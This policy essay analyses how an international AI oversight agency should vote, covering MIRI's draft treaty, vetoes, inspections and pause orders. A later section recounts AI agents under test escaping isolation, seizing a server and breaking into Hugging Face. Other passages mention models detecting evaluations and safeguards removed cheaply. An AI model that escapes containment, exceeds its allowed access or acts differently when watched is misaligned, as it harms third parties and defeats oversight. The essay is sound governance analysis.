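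The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model. The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and smaller ones do not. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep their chips in a monitored data centre.

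The coalition's political body, the Executive Council, starts with only the United States and China but can add members. Its secretariat is the Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes a Council that acts by unanimous consensus.

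In a council of two, the threshold for overturning a staff decision can only be one vote or two. The draft sets it at one, so either government can block a decision alone, as it could under positive consensus. The defaults still matter when both governments stay silent, and they are not the same for every decision.

| Decision | Who acts first | If nobody does anything more | What one Council member can do alone |
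|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a run between the two limits | Inspectors from both countries | No training | Refuse to sign |
| Pause a run that shows worrying behaviour | Technical body | Run stays paused | Veto the order |
| Exempt an activity such as medical AI | Technical body | Exemption stands | Veto it |
| Change a limit in an emergency | Director-General | Change lapses after 30 days | Refuse to extend it |
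| Send chipmaking equipment to another member | Council | No transfer | Block it |
| Hold a challenge inspection | Any member state can ask | No inspection | Block it |
| Find that a state broke the agreement | Any member state can complain | No finding | Block it |
| Sabotage or attack a dangerous AI project | Any member state | Action goes ahead | Nothing through the Council beforehand |

### Permission to train

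By default, a training run may not start. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the data centre and approve it in writing first, even if the company is French or Indian. The inspectors represent their governments, not the agency, and the draft does not require them to give reasons for refusing. American inspectors could delay a Chinese company's run to help an American company, and China could do the same in return. Training runs large enough to need approval might then stop everywhere, which would seriously set back useful applications but would not defeat the purpose of the agreement.

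Once a run has started, the technical body can pause it, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The veto seems to cover these orders too, because the draft lists no exceptions. The United States could therefore lift a pause on an American company, and the draft has no provision for Chinese inspectors to withdraw the approval they gave at the start.

If the technical body decides that it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. This clause could matter a great deal in the early years, because the tools for verification are still immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 proposed ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips, and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four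 years to become widespread enough. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Until the tools improve, the staff would have to rely heavily on on-site inspectors, or order many chips switched off and risk a veto.

### Thirty days for an emergency

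If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. For example, if somebody discovered a method that made training ten times more efficient, the Director-General could lower the threshold for banned training from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ the same day. After 30 days, the old threshold returns unless the Council approves the new one, and either government can block approval.

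Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same speed per chip, 1,600 chips would perform 10²⁴ in a week. Thirty days is therefore long enough to interrupt a run, but if the change lapses, the company could finish the run about a week later.

The draft leaves unclear whether a government can veto the change during the 30 days. The phrase "remain in effect for thirty days" suggests that it cannot, but the general veto has no exception for emergencies. The draft also does not specify whether the Director-General can reissue the same change on day 31.

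Ordinary changes may have a more favourable default than emergency ones. Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions and methods, subject to a Council veto that has no deadline. If both governments stay silent, an ordinary change apparently stands indefinitely, while an emergency change expires after a month. But Article III says that the technical body "proposes" changes, which could mean that ordinary ones need approval too.

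These powers also require a sitting Director-General. The two governments have to agree on each appointment, and the draft does not specify who acts if they cannot. They also have to agree on the budget, which only Council members fund. Either government could therefore disable the technical body, much as the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

### Blocking an inspection of oneself

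Scher and colleagues say they modelled the challenge inspections in their MIRI draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had also influenced Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). But the draft reverses the Convention's voting rule. An inspection needs the Council's consensus instead of going ahead by default, and the suspected state keeps its vote, so China and the United States can each block inspections on their own territory.

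Once the Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country can face up to 20 inspections a year. The procedure is strict for a country without a Council seat, such as Britain, but voluntary for the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power.

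The same applies to findings of breach. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaint can go to the Council, which has no deadline to rule and cannot rule against one of its own members without that member's consent. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's board, but no member of that board can veto a finding against itself.

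Copying the chemical weapons rule more closely would have barred the suspected state from voting. The other Council member would then have decided alone, so each could have inspected the other on demand. The limit of 20 inspections a year would have been the main protection against harassment.

### Do the reasons for the veto hold up?

Scher and colleagues defend their design partly on grounds of speed, arguing that the coalition can adapt to changes in AI more easily if fewer governments have to agree. This is plausible when the danger comes from a third country, because two worried governments can agree faster than fifteen, but much less plausible when it comes from one of the two. Enlarging the Council would also slow it down, since each new member would have a veto.

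Another reason is that the agreement needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also think the Council should reflect how power is actually distributed. But the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that great powers will sometimes accept inspections they cannot veto, although they had less at stake there.

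The veto for two countries also leaves the other members with very little power. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and its amendments bind all other member states, which can neither vote on them nor opt out. A state that leaves has to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join anyway because of American and Chinese influence, and because only members may own such clusters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them warn that a club of advanced states can entrench inequality, or that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. MIRI's draft avoids favouring one superpower over the other, but the objection to a club of advanced states still applies to it.

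The drafts' best argument is that neither the United States nor China would rely on the agency anyway. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments, and each runs its own verification with satellites, spies and informants. If China refused an inspection, the United States would still have its own evidence, and would probably treat the refusal as evidence too.

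But national intelligence is weakest where an inspection would be most useful. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may be unable to see what their rivals do inside military facilities. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the ban's limit in about 12 days. That limit is deliberately cautious, so passing it would not mean anyone had built superintelligence, but a secret project could continue past it.

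The United States could also act on its suspicions without the Council. Article XII allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, against any state if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions are meant to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions have been tried if time allows. The Council reviews them only afterwards, and an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any criticism. The other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after one of its own data centres was bombed.

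A Council member can thus veto an inspection of its own site but cannot veto an attack on it. Scher and colleagues hope that quick rulings will persuade governments to wait before using force, but an accused Council member can block the ruling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it through declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information.

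### An earlier draft with an elected council

MIRI's researchers had previously drafted a more conventional design. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Its *Article III* creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council that the conference elects, and a Technical Secretariat. The conference sets policy, oversees the budget and considers compliance problems that the Council reports.

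Under *Article IV* of that draft, the Council can exempt safe activities from the training limits by a two-thirds vote, so the United States or China could be outvoted. In the later version, the technical body grants the exemptions and each Council member can veto them. The later version also reduces the agency's own monitoring. Under the earlier *Article IX*, the agency places auditors inside high-risk organisations, and under *Article X* it conducts challenge inspections itself. In the later version, the auditors come from the United States and China, and the inspected and requesting states must both approve the inspectors. These changes probably make the draft easier for the two governments to accept, but they give the other members less reason to trust the results.

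### Agencies modelled on the IAEA or ICAO

Other proposals describe what an agency should do in much more detail than how it should vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out five phases for an International AI Agency but no voting rule. National AI safety institutes first test new models and share their methods. Governments then agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency starts to monitor compliance and eventually tries out inspections of data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls for a multilateral body that works much like the IAEA without being identical to it, which also leaves the voting rule open. If such an agency also copied the IAEA's voting rule, an accused state would be protected unless members voted to act against it.

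Scholefield and colleagues, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This gives technical staff a strong power, but those staff work for national governments. If each institute acts only at home, a government can protect its own companies by telling its institute to do nothing, but if the network acts jointly, it needs a voting rule, just as a council does.

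An agency modeled on ICAO could avoid some votes. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation of AI instead of inspecting companies. Other countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. Importing governments would impose the penalty, so the council would not have to vote for sanctions, but someone would still have to decide when a country loses its certificate.

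Proposals with Chinese involvement put more weight on agreement among governments. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, calls for a UN-centred system that is based on broad consensus and is also "authoritative and efficient". These aims conflict when a large country objects to a finding about itself.

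China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) already has a founding agreement. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO's Council makes the decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. If so, the Secretariat makes no decisions of its own that could stand unless overturned. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions a principle of extensive consultation, which suggests a preference for consensus but is not a voting rule.

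## Which decisions of an AI agency could take effect by default?

No agency like the ones in these drafts exists yet. In July, Accascina's *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) pointed out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, and that countries have no shared system for reporting incidents. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety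 safeguards within a year* (2026).

Governments would still have to negotiate the voting rule, and one rule for every decision would probably be a mistake. An agency would make at least six kinds of decision, which differ in how much harm an error or a delay does, whether anyone can undo that harm, and whether outsiders can check the evidence. A decision is best suited to taking effect by default when delay would do more harm than error and the agency can reverse its mistakes.

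The table gives a proposed rule for each, using the invented council of fifteen governments. The government under suspicion cannot vote, but the thresholds count all fifteen members. The numbers are judgments, and a treaty could reasonably use eleven where the table has twelve.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Cost of delay | Can anyone undo it? | Can others check the evidence? | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
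| Publish a technical finding | Damaged reputations, possibly worse | Moderate | Partly, with a correction | Mostly | Public after 14 days unless 12 reject |
| Start an inspection | Some disruption, possible leaks | High, because evidence disappears | Not the leaks | Often not in advance | Goes ahead unless 12 reject within 12 hours |
| Tighten a definition or threshold | Stops harmless work | Grows every year | Yes | Partly | Takes effect after 60 days unless 8 reject |
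| Order a temporary pause | Idle chips and lost time | Possibly very high | Mostly | Mostly | Binds at once; 10 can lift it; ends after 30 days |
| Declare a breach | High, because it may justify force | Moderate | Only on paper | The facts, but less so the legal judgment | Stands after 60 days unless 8 reject |
| Impose a penalty | High | Low | Partly | Depends on the finding of breach | No default; 10 must approve |

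### Findings and inspections

The staff should send a technical finding to every member government without a vote, as the OPCW does with its inspection reports. The council would decide only whether to publish it. The threshold for blocking publication is high, at twelve votes, because suppressing a measurement does not make it wrong. The 14 days give the host time to point out errors and ask the staff to remove trade secrets.

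How well others can check a finding depends on what the staff measured. The staff can count chips and read electricity meters, but a model's behaviour is harder to establish. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Two competent teams might therefore test the same model and disagree, so the staff should publish their methods with the result.

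The best argument for requiring a vote before publication is that a finding could start a war. The MIRI draft permits attacks on a dangerous AI project if there is credible evidence that it exists, and an agency's finding would be very good evidence. A council might want to keep the finding secret while diplomats talk. But the governments capable of attacking would already have it, so hiding it from everyone else would do little to prevent an attack.

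For inspections, even 12 hours may be too long, since an operator can stop a training job and delete its logs in minutes. The threshold for blocking an inspection is high because governments vote before anyone has collected evidence for them to weigh. The agency's staff should be able to start inspections themselves, so that no government has to accuse another by name. A yearly limit on inspections per country would do more to prevent harassment than the vote would.

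Requiring a vote to approve each inspection, as the test-ban treaty does, is easier to justify for AI than for chemicals. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on a few disks, and anyone who copies them has the whole product. One dishonest inspector could give a rival something worth billions of dollars. If inspectors can check a training run using only chip logs and power use, an AI treaty can keep them away from the weights. Otherwise, governments would have good reason to insist on approving each visit.

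### Definitions and thresholds

The EU already uses a reversed vote for an AI threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for the developer. The European Commission can change that number, and under *Article 97* of the Act, the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

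The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, instead decides by consensus, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes. Russia, a member, has reportedly held up many updates to the Arrangement's lists since 2022.

A threshold for AI training gets weaker if nobody updates it. Scher and colleagues expect that better algorithms and data will make models trained at their limit more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement comes into effect. This is a reason to let the staff tighten a threshold by default, and the agency can raise the limit again if it turns out to be too strict. Loosening a threshold should take ten votes in favour, because somebody may train a dangerous model under a limit that is too loose, and lowering the limit afterwards will not get rid of the model.

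A majority of governments could always block a stricter threshold under this rule, and 60 days gives ministries time to consult companies. Opponents could still object that this is lawmaking and that ministers should vote on it openly. They would be right about a large change, since cutting the threshold by a factor of ten might close down an industry. The treaty could allow the staff to halve the threshold at most once a year and require a vote for any larger cut.

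The same argument applies to new subjects. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. No threshold for training would cover that. A rule against it would be a new obligation, and governments should have to accept it expressly, as they do with new chemicals under the Montreal Protocol.

### Pauses

A mistaken pause mostly costs money, because a company can save the model and continue later. A pause order should therefore bind at once, and lifting it should take ten votes because the staff will have had little time to explain their reasons. Because the order is hard to lift, it should end after 30 days, with one renewal if eight governments vote for it.

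However, even a short pause can matter a lot in a race. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At that rate, a 30-day pause would take away about a sixth of an American company's lead. The American government could fairly call that a penalty and demand a vote first. This is a good argument against repeated pauses, but requiring a vote before the first pause would remove most of that pause's value.

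### Breaches and penalties

Of the six decisions, declaring a breach is the one where it is hardest to say whether the decision should take effect by default. If eight votes are enough to reject a declaration, none could stand against a majority of the council, and the reversed vote would only stop members from protecting the accused by abstaining. Independent experts should write the declaration, because inspectors should not judge a case they built themselves. The council can take 60 days to decide, as long as a renewed pause covers the same period.

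Governments could instead vote on the finding in the ordinary way, as the IAEA's members did on Iran, so that they share responsibility for it. This may well be better if the agency depends on the country concerned to keep admitting its inspectors.

Penalties should not take effect by default. EU officials who could have imposed deficit fines by default never proposed a fine above zero, and other governments would have to carry out most useful penalties against a large country. Supporters of automatic penalties can reply that a certain punishment deters more than one that depends on a vote. They can also cite the WTO, which authorised retaliation by default, though this only gave the winning government permission to retaliate. An AI treaty could similarly give members permission by default to stop selling chips to a country in breach, but an order forcing them to stop would need their votes.

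### What a pause order could have done in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The test measured hacking skills, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. The agents escaped from their isolated environment and looked for material that would help them solve the tasks. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

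- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test but advise that the run does not have to stop.
- 5 July: Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the same software.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
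- 19 July: Another alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI starts to stop the runs at 17:37.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, which it makes public the next day.
- 23–29 July: OpenAI shuts down the family of experimental models that was mainly responsible.

Suppose an agency could have ordered OpenAI to pause the tests, and the order took effect when the objection window closed. The table shows when the order would have taken effect.

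| Agency issues the order | 12-hour window | 30-day window | 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first alert | By 28 June | 27 July | 26 August |
| 5 July, compromised server | 6 July | 4 August | 3 September |
| 19 July, later alert | 20 July | 18 August | 17 September |
| 21 July, public disclosure | By 22 July | 20 August | 19 September |

With a 30-day or 60-day window, every order would have come after the intrusion, but with a 12-hour window, an order from 27 June or 5 July would have come in time.

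The June order is hard to imagine, because OpenAI would have had to be under a duty to report the alert at once, and the agency would have had to take it more seriously than OpenAI's own staff did. An order in July is more plausible, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a server. That order could have kept the tests from resuming on 7 July. But the agents' next route to the internet went through a flaw that nobody had found, so the pause might only have postponed the break-in unless OpenAI had used the time to look for the flaw.

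By the time the public learned about the attack, a pause could do little. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack, so the agency would not have known whom to order to stop. OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

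On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, so a 12-hour window would still have been open. An order issued on 21 July could have sped up the later shutdowns by a few days at most, and could have stopped OpenAI from restarting the models without permission.

An order that binds at once avoids most of these delays, and the window then gives governments time to decide whether the order was right. OpenAI had asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August. If the order had dated from 21 July, a 30-day window would have closed six days before the analysis came out, while a 60-day window would have left governments 24 days to read it. At OpenAI's request,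 the analysis covered only events from 7 to 13 July, so it could not have settled whether the company should have stopped the tests in June.

The agency would also have needed a mandate that covered testing, which is when the break-in happened. A treaty that limits only the size of training runs would not have applied.

It is also unclear whether governments would have judged the case on its evidence. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Some governments might have voted to lift a pause order against OpenAI that they would have upheld against a Chinese company.

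### The arguments for default effect

The usual argument for letting decisions take effect by default is that it prevents deadlock. This applies to AI because many governments depend on American or Chinese technology and would rather abstain than vote against either country. However, a government that would not vote for a decision may not help carry it out either, as Russia and China have shown with the sanctions on Iran. A default rule therefore helps most when the agency's own staff can carry out the decision, by publishing or inspecting, and least when the agency needs every member's cooperation.

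A reversed vote also makes it harder for an accused government to block a judgment on itself. Barring that government from voting would achieve part of this without a reversed vote, but its allies could still withhold their votes. The added benefit of a reversed vote therefore depends on how many allies the government has.

The argument from delay looks strongest for AI, but it supports immediate orders and short windows, not a high override threshold. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,600 actions in four and a half days. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, when ambassadors would have struggled to get instructions. Under either voting rule, however, governments can make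 an order bind while they deliberate, so the agency loses no time if they then have to confirm it by an ordinary vote.

### The arguments against it

The agency's staff would make mistakes. OpenAI's responders had the logs on 27 June and still thought the run could continue. An agency's staff would usually know less, and would sometimes halt harmless work over a false alarm. Rost argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the system, and that this becomes less true as AI grows more capable than the people checking it. But ambassadors would not be better judges than the engineers, so giving companies a quick hearing before outside experts would probably correct more errors than asking governments to vote on each finding.

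Letting decisions take effect by default also gives governments more reason to capture the director-general's post or keep it empty. A single long term would give the director-general less reason to please governments once appointed, and a deputy who takes over automatically would keep a vacancy from disabling the agency. Neither measure helps if governments choose the wrong person.

Leaks are harder to put right than bad decisions. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan that verification may expose sensitive information. Companies already worry about leaks. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model on its own computers, and counted it as a benefit that the stolen credentials stayed on those computers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's own store. An agency with copies of every laboratory's records would be an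 attractive target. Inspectors could instead read records on site and take away only their conclusions, but other governments would then find it harder to check the inspectors' work.

Finally, the United States or China might refuse to join an agency whose decisions take effect by default. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that pattern holds, they may refuse any serious limit, even if offered a veto. If they are undecided, a reversed vote could deter them from joining. But if a great power could veto inspections of itself, its membership would give the others little assurance. The objection is weakest for technical findings, which don't require anyone to act, and strongest for penalties.

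### Designs in between

A decision can take effect by default and then expire, like emergency changes in the MIRI draft. This limits the damage from a mistake and should make the rule easier to accept. But opponents only have to wait, because the order ends after 30 days unless its supporters find enough votes to renew it. Abstentions therefore help the company again. In the July case, a pause issued on 21 July would have ended just before the independent review appeared. The treaty could let a pause continue until a review is finished, with a final date so that the reviewers cannot extend it indefinitely.

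Another compromise is to let findings stand by default but require a vote for penalties. The table above takes this approach. It is almost the reverse of the EU's deficit rules, under which governments vote on the findings and the fine stands by default. A finding can be useful even without a penalty, because individual governments can use it to justify their own export controls, and a company may prefer to fix a problem before customers and insurers hear about it. But the offender may still escape punishment. OPCW investigators blamed Syria's government for gas attacks, and the Security Council did not punish it.

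A treaty could also require both a majority and the support of a named power for an override. Suppose that rejecting an inspection takes eight votes, including at least one from the United States or China. If the inspection is in the United States, which cannot vote on its own case, the eight must include China. China can then keep the inspection going by withholding its vote, and the United States can do the same for an inspection in China. Neither country's allies could block an inspection of it without its rival's vote. This rule would suit two governments that each value inspecting the other more than avoiding inspection. Governments with the opposite priorities would oppose it and demand a right to block inspections alone.

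Experts could review the evidence before the window for overturning a decision opens. For a declaration of breach, this would give governments a better basis for judgment than the staff's word, and let the accused answer the evidence before anyone votes. It would also delay the decision. If a 60-day window had opened only when the METR and Redwood analysis appeared, it would have closed on 25 October, more than three months after the break-in. That delay may be acceptable for a declaration of breach, but a pause has to take effect first, with the expert review done while it is in force.
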